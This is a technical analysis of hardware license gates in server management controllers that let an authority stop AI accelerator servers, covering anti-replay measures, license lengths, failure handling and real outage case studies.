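| Rollback protection | Its own version of this on some models only | A minimum firmware version stored in the root of trust |

The signature check on the BMC's firmware already keeps an owner from replacing the public key. But firmware from before the license check would still have a genuine signature from the manufacturer, so an owner could reinstall it and run the server without a license. Rollback protection prevents this by rejecting firmware below a minimum version. Petrie proposes that owners raise that minimum when they install the new firmware and then prove through attestation that they have done so.

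The clock is the hardest requirement to meet. In normal use a TPM's timer moves only forward, but it stops when the TPM has no power, so it cannot measure how long a server is unplugged. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker might slow a clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. Each license includes the time it was signed, and the BMC could move its clock forward to that time, but never back. The signing time is recent because the authority must have signed after the gate created the nonce. Between licenses the BMC would still depend on the timer, and the hours limit would partly compensate for any error.

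It would also be safer for the root of trust to make the final decision, because if the BMC asked a separate TPM for the counter value, an owner might be able to fake the answer on the wires between them. Ansari rates licensing with remote attestation as near-term if it builds on existing commercial security features, but says it needs research if it must withstand a government with physical access to the hardware.

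### Replay, copying and stockpiling

An owner who cannot forge a license may still try to get more from a genuine one.

Replay means using the same license again on the same server. License numbers prevent this if the gate uses a protected counter to store the highest number used so far. Nonces also prevent it, because an old license contains the wrong nonce. Petrie's 2025 paper describes two ways to keep nonces from repeating. One is to draw a random 128-bit number. Even after 36 trillion licenses, he puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The other is to join the device's identity to a stored count of licenses. This needs no random number generator but uses up a fuse for each license, so daily licenses for five years would take about 2,000 fuses.

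An owner could try to copy one license onto many servers. The device identity in the license prevents this only if each server has a different identity that its owner cannot change. A serial number is not enough, because an owner can move a sticker, as allegedly happened in the Liaw case, and can often rewrite an electronic serial number. The gate should instead prove its identity with a private key. An operating license also could not use the "Capacity" option in DMTF's format, because that option authorizes a number of devices without specifying which ones.

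A key in the BMC's security chip identifies only that chip, not the accelerators. The license could also list the accelerators' identities, but the GPU tray seems to run on main power, so the BMC probably could not read them until it had turned on the server. It would then have to compare them with the list and shut the server down again if they didn't match.

Stockpiling means collecting licenses while the authority is still issuing them, so that the chip can keep running after the authority stops. In the 2024 design, an owner could ask for more than the chip needs. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. Nonces help because the owner cannot obtain a license for a nonce that does not exist yet. An owner could still stockpile by loading one license, requesting another immediately, and letting the allowances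 add up.

Expiry dates are a better defense. Two licenses signed on the same day with the same term run out together, so the second adds nothing. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point about real-time clocks, which would let a license set a deadline for activating it. All these defenses also reduce the reserve that a lawful owner could keep for an outage at the authority, and the length of the license determines how much reserve remains.

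### Sites with no internet connection

None of this requires the server to be online. Even at a connected site, one relay machine on the management network would probably collect the requests and return the licenses. The relay doesn't have to be trustworthy, because although it can lose or delay a license, any license it forged or altered would fail the signature check. For the same reason, Petrie has the regulator sign licenses and the chip manufacturers distribute them from their existing servers.

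At an air-gapped site, which has no outside connection, staff would carry the files on a storage device. Each request or license is a few hundred bytes, so a full set for 10,000 servers would be only a few megabytes. The delay matters more than the file size. If a courier needs two days each way and the authority needs three to decide, the gate has to create its request at least a week before the current license ends. It also has to keep the request's nonce until the new license arrives, because a BMC that lost the nonce would reject the license.

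Using nonces also requires data to leave the site. Petrie estimates that his 2025 design would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and acknowledges this may worry the operators of air-gapped data centers. A gate in the BMC would need only one 16-byte nonce for the whole server. Security staff could read every other field in the request, but could not tell a random number from 16 bytes of encrypted secrets.

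A site that objects to this could use the numbered licenses from the 2024 design. After the operator registers the servers once, the authority could send licenses, even several months' worth at a time, without receiving anything back. The authority would no longer be assured that each license was issued in response to a recent request from a working gate, and it would lose the attestation that would reveal stockpiling.

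### Several authorities signing together

Whoever holds the signing key decides which servers run, so *Resourced Authority* treats control of the key as the source of governing power. The paper allows for a regulator to hold the key, or for a group of representatives to share it so that a minimum number of them must act together to use it.

Petrie suggests requiring signatures from all regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds, mainly to protect against a leaked key. If a license needs *k* signatures from *n* regulators, a thief with *k* − 1 keys cannot make one, but *n* − *k* + 1 regulators can block every license by refusing to sign. If two of three signatures are required, neither a thief with one key nor a single regulator who refuses to sign can defeat the system. If all three are required, a thief needs every key, but any one regulator can shut down every server by refusing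 to sign new licenses when the current ones end.

The gate could check this by storing all *n* public keys and counting the valid signatures, which is simple but requires new firmware whenever the membership changes. Alternatively, the authorities could use a threshold signature, in which each holds a share of one private key and enough shares together produce one ordinary signature. The gate would then need only one public key, regardless of how many authorities there were.

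A related idea is to require several parties to approve a training run before it starts. Ansari rates it as speculative and found no prototype. He lists open questions about key management, how to choose the signatories, delays, and what happens when a signatory does not respond. These questions also apply to operating licenses, although delay is a smaller problem because the authorities can sign each license days before the server needs it.

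Shared signing of licenses would also achieve little if the manufacturer could still change the BMC's firmware on its own. An update with a different public key, or with no license check, would bypass all the authorities. Petrie and Aarne address this by having their security processor accept an update only if enough of the designated parties have approved it. A BMC would need the same rule in its root of trust, and every routine bug fix would then have to wait for those approvals.

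## How long should a license last, and is a check at power-on enough?

A check at power-on is not enough, because it cannot stop a server that is already running. A server that starts on the last day of its license could run for months after the license expires, until something cuts its power. The gate also needs a timer that can turn off a running server. The length of the license then determines how long a smuggled server can run after the authority stops renewing its license, and how long a lawful server can run while the authority is unreachable.

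A power-on check would still catch some smuggled servers. Smugglers have to unplug a server to ship it, so it must pass at least one check after it arrives. But a front company like the one in the Liaw case could supply a valid license for that first start. If the authority discovered the fraud a month later, it couldn't block the server until the server lost power again.

### How often a busy server loses power

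A server could run for months between power-on checks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that failures and maintenance interrupted the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 language model 466 times in 54 days, with 47 interruptions planned and 419 unexpected. The job used up to 16,384 accelerators, or 2,048 servers with eight accelerators each. Even if every interruption had power-cycled one server, each server would have lost power only once every 237 days on average (2,048 × 54 ÷ 466). If the interruptions had hit servers at random, about 37% of servers would have gone 237 days without one.

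Newer data give intervals of roughly the same size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one per server every 435 days. The paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another. With eight GPUs per server, that is one failure per server every 156 days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of 63 servers with newer Nvidia B200 accelerators, which had 17 failures in 55 days, or one per server every 204 days.

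Most of these events probably did not cut a server's power. According to Lablup, some GPU errors need only a program restart, others need a GPU reset, and a GPU that loses its connection to the host needs a server reboot. Only two of the 17 failures were of this last type, although two more servers became unreachable and may also have needed a reboot. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two other estimates. Restarting training on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarting the training processes could fix 73%.

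Servers that answer users' requests restart their software much more often, but these restarts rarely involve the power supply either. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) counts 5,762 software restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster of 918 GPUs, or about one every two and a half days for every eight GPUs. In at least 4,443 of them, the software came back on the same GPUs with no sign of a GPU reset.

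Maintenance could shorten the wait for the next power-on, since a single upgrade may reboot many servers. But a reboot does not always cut main power, and an owner who knew that the next power-on would fail could postpone upgrades and install backup power. A few unreliable servers also account for much of the trouble in a cluster; at Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. A healthy server could therefore run for much longer than the average.

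### Turning off a running server

A BMC could stop a server in two stages, first requesting an orderly shutdown and then cutting the power. The sequence below is extrapolated from the controls that BMCs already have.

1. A timer counts down to the end of the license and any grace period. The BMC warns the operator's management software well in advance.
2. Some minutes before the deadline, the BMC requests an orderly shutdown, for example by briefly pressing the power button electronically. The operating system can then close its files, and training software can save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume.
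3. The BMC monitors the power signals to see whether the host has turned off.
4. If the host is still on at the deadline, the BMC cuts its main power. It then refuses every power-on request until somebody loads a new license.

The forced power-off is necessary because the owner controls the operating system and can set it to ignore a shutdown request. Because the request comes before the deadline, ignoring it gains the owner no extra time. If the ordinary power-off failed on a server like Argus, the BMC's card could also withdraw the standby enable signal, which would remove every supply voltage from the main board.

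The timer has to keep counting when the BMC restarts. OpenBMC is designed to leave the host running during a BMC restart, so if the restart also reset the timer, an owner could keep restarting the BMC and never reach the deadline. This is another reason to put the timer in the root of trust.

The advance warning matters most for large jobs. In ordinary synchronous training, all the GPUs have to work together, so losing one server stops the rest. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting such a job on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With enough notice, an operator could save a checkpoint and swap in a licensed spare at a convenient time.

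### Validity, renewal and grace

The timer's deadline depends on the validity period *T*, which is how long one license lets a server run, and the grace period *G*, which is how much longer the server can run after the license expires. The owner chooses when to renew. Let *r* be the fraction of *T* that passes before the server gets its next license, so *r* = 0.5 means it renews halfway through.

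Suppose the authority decides to withdraw a server's license just after signing a new one. The server can use the whole validity period and then the whole grace period, so it can run for at most

*T* + *G*.

Now suppose that the authority breaks down just before a lawful server is due to renew. The server has already used *rT* of its license and has (1 − *r*)*T* left, followed by the grace period. It can therefore survive an outage of at least

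(1 − *r*)*T* + *G*.

An outage that starts earlier in the license leaves the server with more time. These formulas assume that the server keeps running through the grace period and that renewal is immediate when the authority is working.

With a seven-day license, renewal halfway through and a three-day grace period, a server whose license is withdrawn can run for up to 7 + 3 = 10 days. A lawful server can keep running for at least 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 days during an outage. With a one-day license, renewal halfway through and no grace period, the server with the withdrawn license can run for up to one day, and the lawful server can run through an outage for at least 12 hours.

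| Validity period | Renewal | Grace period | Longest run after withdrawal | Outage a lawful server always survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Every 3.5 days (*r* = 0.5) | 3 days | 10 days | 6.5 days |
| 7 days | Every day (*r* = 1/7) | 3 days | 10 days | 9 days |
| 1 day | Every 12 hours (*r* = 0.5) | None | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 1 day | Every hour (*r* = 1/24) | None | 1 day | 23 hours |

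Earlier renewal better protects lawful servers against outages without giving smuggled ones more time, because *T* + *G* does not depend on *r*. In the seven-day example, switching to daily renewal adds two and a half days of protection. However, the authority has to sign three and a half times as many licenses, and a gate that uses up a fuse for each license would run out of fuses sooner.

This benefit depends on licenses having expiry dates. If allowances added up instead, as in Petrie's 2025 design, an owner who renewed early could run a chip for longer than *T* + *G* after the authority stopped issuing licenses.

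The longest run after withdrawal always exceeds the guaranteed outage protection by *rT*, the time between renewals. Renewing more often shrinks this difference but can't reverse it. A rule that lets every lawful server survive a 10-day outage therefore also lets a smuggled server run for at least 10 days after withdrawal, because a server can't distinguish an authority that refuses to renew from one that is offline.

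The two formulas also show when a group of servers would shut down if the authority withdrew all their licenses at once. If their renewal times were evenly spread, the servers in the seven-day example would stop one after another between 6.5 and 10 days after the withdrawal. With one-day licenses and renewal every 12 hours, they would stop between 12 and 24 hours after it.

Sites without an internet connection need longer licenses because slow delivery leaves less time to cover an outage. With the seven-day courier and approval process in the earlier example, starting renewal halfway through a 30-day license would leave 15 − 7 = 8 days for an outage, plus any grace period. A seven-day license with a three-day grace period would not work at such a site, because starting renewal halfway through would leave only 6.5 days, including the grace period, for a seven-day process.

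The right length also depends on what the authority wants to stop. In smuggling cases, discovering the fraud usually takes much longer than a license would last. In the Liaw case, the servers would have had about three months of use even if the auditors had recognized the replicas at once. Limiting servers to one day of running after a license is withdrawn, instead of 10, would have prevented only nine days of use.

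Those nine days could matter much more if the authority wanted to halt an AI system with dangerous capabilities. A one-day license would serve that aim better, but if owners renewed halfway through each license, a 12-hour outage could begin to stop their servers. Petrie recommends making licenses valid for long enough, such as days, that contact can be restored by another route, for example a satellite link, if the network fails.

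### Why not send a message to stop?

The authority can't reliably avoid the wait by sending the BMC a signed order to turn the server off immediately, because an operator can block this remote kill switch by unplugging the network cable. An operator who wanted to stay connected could instead set the relay machine to deliver licenses and discard stop orders. Petrie's 2025 design also relies on expiring permission because no "off" signal can reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown location.

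Disguising the stop order as a license would not help much. An operator who suspected a trick could wait until the current license had almost expired before loading the next file, and would lose almost no running time if the file turned out to be a stop order. Requiring a signed message every hour to confirm that the authority had not ordered a stop would amount to a one-hour license, and a lawful server would stop after an hour's outage unless it had a grace period.

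A stop order could still work if the operator doesn't want to block it, but such an operator would probably turn the server off when asked.

### The same problem with web certificates

A similar choice arises with website certificates, which are signed files that let a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. A thief who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers receive notice that its issuer has revoked it. Revocation, the counterpart of a stop order, has worked poorly.

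The CA/Browser Forum is the group of certificate issuers and browser makers that agrees the rules for certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) says that issuers do not always revoke a bad certificate on time, and that browsers have to query another service to find out, which may be slow or fail to respond. The ballot calls validity periods "incredibly reliable" because browsers can enforce them without querying another service.

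The Forum has therefore decided to reduce the maximum validity period of certificates in stages. It was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200. According to the rule text on PKI Solutions' website, it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and finally to 47 days in March 2029.

Some certificates already last about as long as the licenses in the seven-day example. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, now offers certificates valid for 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). DigiCert, another issuer, explains that certificates that expire within seven days do not have to support revocation, so in practice the rules allow issuers to wait up to a week for a certificate to expire instead of revoking it.

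The same formulas apply, with no grace period. *Profile selection*, a guide to the certificate-renewal program acme.sh, gives an example in which the program renews a 160-hour certificate after three days, so *r* is 0.45. A thief could use a stolen key for at most 160 hours, and the website could keep working through any outage of up to 88 hours at its issuer.

But most websites have not made this choice. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, gives 90 days as the default and says the vast majority of its certificates still last that long. The organization originally chose 90 days because it was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand. McPherrin says Let's Encrypt has no plan to make the six-day version the default, because not every site has automated its renewals or is comfortable with such a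 short period. A license authority could likewise start with long licenses and shorten them once operators show that their renewal systems work.

An issuer outage could be harder on licensed servers than on websites. A website whose issuer is offline can get a certificate from a competitor, and there are many (25 issuers voted for the Forum's new limits). A licensed server could switch issuers only if its gate already accepted the other issuer's signature.

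## What should a server do when it cannot renew its license?

A server that cannot renew its license should keep running for a limited time, warn its operator, and then shut down in an orderly way, even when the cause is an outage at the license authority. This will sometimes stop a server whose operator did nothing wrong, but if servers could keep running indefinitely without renewal, an operator could evade the license check by unplugging a network cable.

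When the gate cannot complete the license check, it can either fail open, which lets the server run, or fail closed, which stops it. These terms are clearer than "fail-safe", which only means that a broken device ends up in its less dangerous state. The authority would call a stopped server safe because nobody can misuse it, but a hospital that needs the server to analyze scans would call a running one safe.

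If the gate fails open, the server runs whenever the gate can't complete its check, so the holder of a smuggled server only has to disconnect it from the management network or never load a license. Petrie's chip design, which he calls a "deadman's switch", fails closed. A gate that fails closed still lets the server run after a failed renewal until the loaded license expires.

Failing open can suit a company that has something else to withhold. According to Juniper's *Subscription Status*, customers' networks continue to operate after a subscription expires, but without support. After 90 days, Juniper can also restrict or end their access to its management portal. A smuggler who does not rely on vendor support would lose very little.

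### Four reasons a renewal can fail

The authority may have refused the license. It could be right or relying on an outdated ownership record, so it should return a signed refusal that gives the reason and a way to appeal. The refusal should not shorten the server's current license, because that would give even lawful operators a reason to discard the refusal.

The server may instead be unable to reach the authority. The operator then needs another way to get the license, such as a courier, but the server should not get extra time, because an operator could hide a refusal and claim an outage. Citrix's notices to customers distinguish an expired license from lost contact with the management center, but its network appliances get a 30-day grace period in either case, so claiming an outage gains no extra time.

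A third possibility is that the BMC has crashed or is restarting. The host should then keep running, as it normally does today. In an OpenBMC design document, Geissler (2020) describes how a BMC restarts while the host is running. The BMC's software checks whether main power is on and whether the host is running. If both are true, it creates files that make the usual power-on programs skip their work. Dell also says, in instructions that cover its eight-GPU XE9680 server, that restarting the BMC may take a minute or longer and does not affect the running operating system.

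A license gate should still let the host keep running while the BMC restarts. If the host needed a continuous permission signal from the BMC, every BMC restart would cut the power. The logic chip could instead hold the last permission while the root of trust counts down to the deadline. If the BMC had not returned by then, the root of trust would put the host back into reset. Without that backup, an owner could load one license and then crash the BMC on purpose to keep the host running past the deadline.

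After a restart, the BMC also needs a record that the server has a valid license. IBM's systems already solve a similar problem, according to Geissler. The host's firmware writes a particular value in a processor register once it can start an operating system without the BMC. If the BMC later fails to reach the host but finds that value, it leaves the host running and logs an error. A gate could keep its license record in the root of trust, where the BMC could read it after a restart. Dell lets operators reset a BMC to its factory settings, and such a reset should not erase the record.

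Finally, the gate's hardware may be faulty. A new license would not help if the security chip could no longer check it or record it as used. The operator would have to replace the chip or the card that carries it, and the authority would have to register the new chip's identity. The authority should stop licensing the old identity then, or an owner could falsely report a fault and get licenses for two machines. Petrie and Aarne's design goals for hardware that enforces rules on accelerators include infrequent false alarms and little loss of reliability. They suggest allowing regular maintenance or tolerating the failure of some parts.

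### A staged response

The schedule below uses the earlier example of a seven-day license, renewal halfway through, and a three-day grace period. Times are measured from when the last license was signed. The stages are extrapolated from existing server controls and commercial licensing.

| Stage | Start | What the server does | Who learns of it | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | After 3.5 days, when the first renewal fails | Runs normally while the BMC keeps trying to renew | The operator's technicians, through their management software | Somebody loads a new license |
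| Grace period | After 7 days, when the license expires | Runs normally | The operator's managers, and the authority, which contacts the registered owner | Somebody loads a new license |
| Restricted running | After 9 days | Slows its accelerators | Everyone with work on the server | A new license restores full speed |
| Orderly shutdown | 30 minutes before the end of the tenth day | Saves work and turns off, or loses power at the deadline | The operating system and the software that assigns jobs | A new license cancels the shutdown if it arrives in time |
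| Refusal to power on | After 10 days | Keeps only the BMC and standby circuits on | Anyone who tries to start it | Somebody loads a new license and turns the server on |

The messages should include the cause and the time left. The cause tells a technician whether to check the network ("authority unreachable") or call the authority ("license refused"). The authority can also warn the owner without a message from the server, because its records show which licenses have expired without a replacement. This would help if the operator's management software had failed and could not deliver the server's warnings.

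Restricted running takes up the last day of the grace period, so it doesn't give a smuggled server extra time. The server should also be able to restart at any point before the deadline. If it couldn't, an operator with a renewal problem might put off urgent repairs, and the authority would gain nothing because the deadline would stay the same.

OpenBMC already has a soft power-off, which the gate could use for the orderly shutdown, and a hard power-off, which it could use at the deadline. The BMC stays on, so a technician does not have to open the server to recover it.

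### Slowing the accelerators

Restricted running requires a control that the owner's operating system can't override. *Power Throttling of High Performance Computing (HPC) Platform Components*, a 2023 US patent application, describes a similar control, in which the server's BMC works with a second BMC, much like Nvidia's HMC, on the accelerator tray. When the server uses too much power, its BMC signals the tray's BMC to slow some accelerators more than others. A license can determine which ones slow first and by how much.

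These licenses are commercial, with sample prices of $0.50 an hour for AI work and $0.10 for encryption. The tray's BMC applies a license by changing settings such as the accelerators' clock speeds or the number of cores they can use. A server can therefore start with limited capabilities and receive more when a customer needs them, which is close to what restricted running requires. But in this design excess power use triggers throttling, so a license gate would need to add expiry as a trigger. The application also doesn't show that anyone has built the system.

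Slowing a server could replace a shutdown only if the slowing were severe. According to the application, the usual emergency response slows the host processor and can reduce the whole server's performance by up to 95%. If a gate slowed the accelerators that much, 1,000 smuggled servers would do about as much work as 50 normal ones. With a 50% reduction, they would do as much as 500.

Power caps in existing products show that a management controller can slow hardware, but they would need changes to enforce a license. Red Hat's *Power Capping* describes an HP feature in which a management processor slows the server's main processors independently of the operating system. Nvidia's *Power Capping* covers the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor and BMC. The cap in its example ranges from 200 to 300 watts, and changes take effect only after the card's processor restarts. A license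 gate would need to cut power further and do so while the accelerators are running.

Restricted running would also affect some jobs more than others. A server that answers users' requests would answer fewer of them. In synchronous training, a single restricted server could slow a job that uses thousands of servers, so the operator would probably replace the restricted server at once. A manufacturer could leave out this stage and rely on earlier warnings without giving smuggled servers any more time.

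### Two products that stopped without a check-in or license

Intel Anti-Theft Technology was a subscription service that could stop a laptop from starting. Intel's 2011 technology brief says that an administrator could lock a lost laptop remotely, and that a local timer or missed connections to a server could also lock it. McAfee's *Set the auto-lock timer* gives a default limit of 21 days without an internet connection for the Intel-branded service and seven for the McAfee-branded version. Owners could change the limit. Sony's *Learn more about Intel Anti-Theft technology* says the timer was in hardware so that a thief could not defeat it.

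The owner could unlock the laptop with a password. McAfee's *Unlock your device* says that owners who had forgotten it could use another computer to enter a 26-character identifier, displayed on the laptop, on the service's website and get a temporary recovery code.

Lawful owners still had problems. WinMagic's *Intel AT was enabled; Device has since been re-imaged* describes a customer who replaced the software on a computer without first turning off the protection. The new software lacked the check-in program, but the timer was still active, so the computer locked every 10 minutes. A gate in the BMC would avoid this failure because it would not depend on the host's software to renew. Sony also told owners to suspend the service before sending in a laptop for repair, and warned that it might return a locked one unrepaired.

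The service's closure left a longer-lasting problem. Intel's *Error Message* says the company discontinued the service on March 31, 2015, and ended support that December. In *Help* (2020), a thread on Dell's customer forum, a desktop owner asked how to get past an Anti-Theft lock. Another user posted McAfee's support article, which said that owners of version 1.5 could no longer reach the recovery website and that McAfee's staff had no access to owners' unlock passwords. An owner of that version who had forgotten the password apparently had no official way left to unlock the machine.

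A license authority could also close or lose its signing keys. Petrie warns that losing every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips that depend on them, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Backups don't help if the authority shuts down deliberately, so it would first have to transfer its keys to a successor or sign a final update that removes the license check.

Cisco Meraki has a gentler policy for lapsed licenses on its network equipment, which customers manage through a cloud service. Under one licensing plan, all of a customer's licenses end on the same date. According to Cisco Meraki's *Co-Term License Problem*, the equipment then works normally for 30 more days while the customer receives weekly e-mail reminders. Customers may be able to reset this grace period once, but administrators cannot see how many days remain. After the grace period, the devices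 stop carrying users' traffic but keep a management connection to check for new licenses. Adding the missing licenses restores compliance automatically. However, a single unlicensed device triggers this process for the customer's whole organization, whereas a separate license for each server would limit the shutdown to the unlicensed server.

Cisco Meraki's *Meraki Subscription License Out of Compliance* describes a different plan with the same 30-day grace period. After that, customers can no longer configure or monitor their devices, but the devices keep their last licensed settings. If a customer has too many devices of one type, the company disables management of the most recently added ones first.

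Cisco Meraki handles a lost connection separately. Its devices generally keep carrying traffic when they cannot reach the cloud, although some restart after eight hours to try to restore the connection. Meraki risks little by allowing this, since a customer who disconnects a device also loses cloud management. Someone with a smuggled server can disconnect its BMC from the outside world without losing anything they need, so a license gate can't be as lenient.

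### Override codes, spare licenses and local relays

An emergency override code could follow Intel's recovery process. The operator would telephone the authority's staff and read out a request shown by the locked server, and the staff would reply with a code that worked once, on that server, for three days. This would help a lawful operator whose network or renewal software had failed. An evader could try to talk the staff into issuing a code, so the staff would have to check the caller as carefully as they check an ordinary application. Intel's lock, which was meant to stop thieves, could also be opened with a password known to the owner. That would not work here because a license check has to be able to stop the owner.

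A code kept in the operator's safe would work even if nobody at the authority answered the phone. But a smuggler could use it too, so a three-day code would let a server run for up to 13 days after its license was withdrawn, instead of 10. A master code for every server would be far more dangerous, because anyone who got hold of a leaked copy could unlock all of them.

Spare licenses held on site carry a similar risk. Four extra weekly licenses with consecutive dates could keep a lawful server running through a month-long outage, but a smuggler who received the files with the server could run it for just as long. For the authority, five consecutive weekly licenses are no safer than one five-week license. An independent auditor could reduce the risk by holding the spares and releasing them only during a confirmed outage. Spares would work only with numbered licenses, not with nonces.

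If an operator knows that a site will be offline, it is simpler to request a longer license in advance. Intel's service had an equivalent for travelers. McAfee's *Set vacation mode* explains that owners could turn off the lock timer before a trip, but that the laptop had to go online once to receive the change.

A local relay that only stores and forwards licenses does not help an evader, but it cannot keep a lawful operator's servers licensed through a long outage. A relay with its own signing key could renew licenses while the site was cut off, but an evader could move it with the servers and keep licensing them.

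The authority could limit that risk by giving the relay a certificate that covered only listed servers and expired after 14 days. The gates would have to reject any license that expired later than the certificate. Even if each license lasted only an hour, the relay could keep renewing it until the certificate expired. With a three-day grace period, a smuggled server could therefore run for up to 17 days after the authority stopped renewing the certificate.

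## What could stop many lawful servers at once?

A fault that many servers share could stop thousands of lawful ones at once, so it matters far more than failures that affect one server at a time. The cause could be a bug in the license check, an expired certificate, an outage at the license authority, the loss of its signing keys, a mistaken or coerced refusal to renew, or an attacker who takes over the gates.

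### Why isolated failures matter little

A training job on 2,048 servers, each renewing its seven-day license every 3.5 days, would need about 585 renewals a day. If 1 renewal in 10,000 failed and nobody fixed the problem before the server shut down, one server would stop about every 17 days. Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used the same number of servers, had 8.6 interruptions a day, so license failures would add less than 1% to that number. At ten times that failure rate, they would add about 7%. The operator could replace the stopped servers with spares it already keeps for broken hardware.

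Each server in this example renews about 104 times a year, so it has about a 1% chance of stopping in any one year. If each isolated stoppage lasted a day, these stoppages would take about 96 years to add up to the running time lost in one day when every server stopped. Spares would not help on such a day, because they would have the same fault.

### What a day's stoppage would cost

Renting one Nvidia B200 cost about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August 2026, according to Silicon Data's figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a similar median of $5.45 for a group of new chips that includes the B200.

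At Silicon Data's prices, an eight-GPU server that stops for a day loses about $1,100 of computing. A cluster of 2,048 such servers (16,384 GPUs) would lose 393,216 GPU-hours, worth $2.2 to $2.3 million, or just under $1.2 million if the GPUs were H100s at just under $3 an hour. A site with 100,000 B200s would lose $13 to $14 million.

These estimates may soon be out of date. Silicon Data's prices imply that B200 rents rose by 10 to 20% between January and August, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a 120% rise since January, according to another data firm, Ornn. Rent also leaves out the harm to people who depend on the servers. After an isolated failure, a customer can rent elsewhere at roughly the market price, but if every licensed server stopped, there would be little left to rent.

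### Bugs that wait for a trigger

VMware's ESX software lets one physical server run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. On August 12, 2008, virtual machines on recently updated servers would not start, and an error message appeared saying that the product had expired. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the failure to a "build timeout" that the company had mistakenly left enabled in the released version. VMware said "many" customers were affected but gave no number. It aimed to release a patch by 6 p.m. Pacific time the same day and a corrected installer a day later.

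A similar fault in a license gate would be more severe. Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, understood that virtual machines already running would keep running. A gate with a timer could also turn off running servers. VMware's customers could also set their clocks back to before August 12, although the company warned that this could break databases and mail servers. Server owners would not have that option with a license gate, because its clock must never move back. When asked for a patch that would open a "licensing backdoor", VMware replied that its code had no such backdoor.

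Manufacturers usually guard against bugs with a staged release, installing new firmware on a few servers first and waiting for problems. But a fault like VMware's has no effect until the date that triggers it, and by then the firmware may be on every server. To find it, testers would have to run the firmware with the clock set forward, preferably by several years.

New data can also trigger an old bug. On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud's system for checking quotas crashed around the world. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that a region-by-region release had not exposed the bug because no policy had yet made the system run the faulty code. Then someone entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds. According to Google's report, republished by the software company Ventrata, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the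 faulty code everywhere within 40. The restarting systems then overloaded some of the larger regions.

A license authority could cause the same kind of failure by adding a field to its licenses that existing firmware could not read. Staggered renewals would limit the damage. If servers renew every 3.5 days at evenly spread times, 1 in 84 renews each hour, so an authority that noticed the problem after an hour would have sent the new format to about 24 of the 2,048 servers. Those servers would keep their old licenses unless the bug also damaged the stored copy.

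Petrie accepts that flaws in his on-chip locks could block lawful use, but he expects chip designers to control the risk with the techniques they use for other circuits. The VMware and Google cases raise some doubt about this, because both companies had established ways of testing and releasing software and the faults still got through.

### An expired certificate

On December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that mobile networks used to manage phones' connections. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) says the problem affected two versions of the software and customers in multiple countries. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reported that tens of millions of subscribers lost mobile data on O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. Telstra, an Australian network that also worked with Ericsson, said it was unaffected.

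Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by Britain's communications regulator, reports that O2's network failed at 4:30 a.m., when the certificate expired. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a fix, and O2 then restored service in phases to avoid overloading the network.

Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the software, and nobody had warned O2 of the risk. Ofcom found no breach because it did not think O2 could feasibly have done more beforehand. Ofcom now expects networks to ask their suppliers how they manage certificates. The operator of a licensed server would be in O2's position, since the manufacturer and the authority would choose the dates inside the gate.

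If the authority's public key came in a certificate, every gate would reject new licenses once that certificate expired. If gates checked the certificate only when loading a license, servers with a license already loaded would keep running for another 6.5 to 10 days, assuming a three-day grace period. That might be enough time to install a new certificate. If gates checked the certificate continuously, all the servers would stop as soon as it expired, so a designer should avoid continuous checks unless there is a strong reason for them.

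### An outage at the authority

An October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud company, is a useful comparison for a license authority, partly because AWS also uses expiring permissions for its servers. A fault in the automatic management of network addresses made an important database unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. the next day.

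AWS's management software keeps a lease on each physical server in the region by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks depend on the database, so they failed and the leases began to run out. Customers' virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

The database recovered after about two and a half hours. The management software then tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, which created still more work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, waited much longer because Redshift replaces servers whose credentials have expired, and it could not start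 the replacements. AWS finished restoring those customers' clusters more than 28 hours after the outage began.

An authority outage of 14 and a half hours would stop no server in the earlier seven-day example. In the one-day example, servers would begin to stop after 12 hours, and about a fifth of the 2,048 (some 430) would be off by the end of the outage. An outage of 28 hours would stop all of them.

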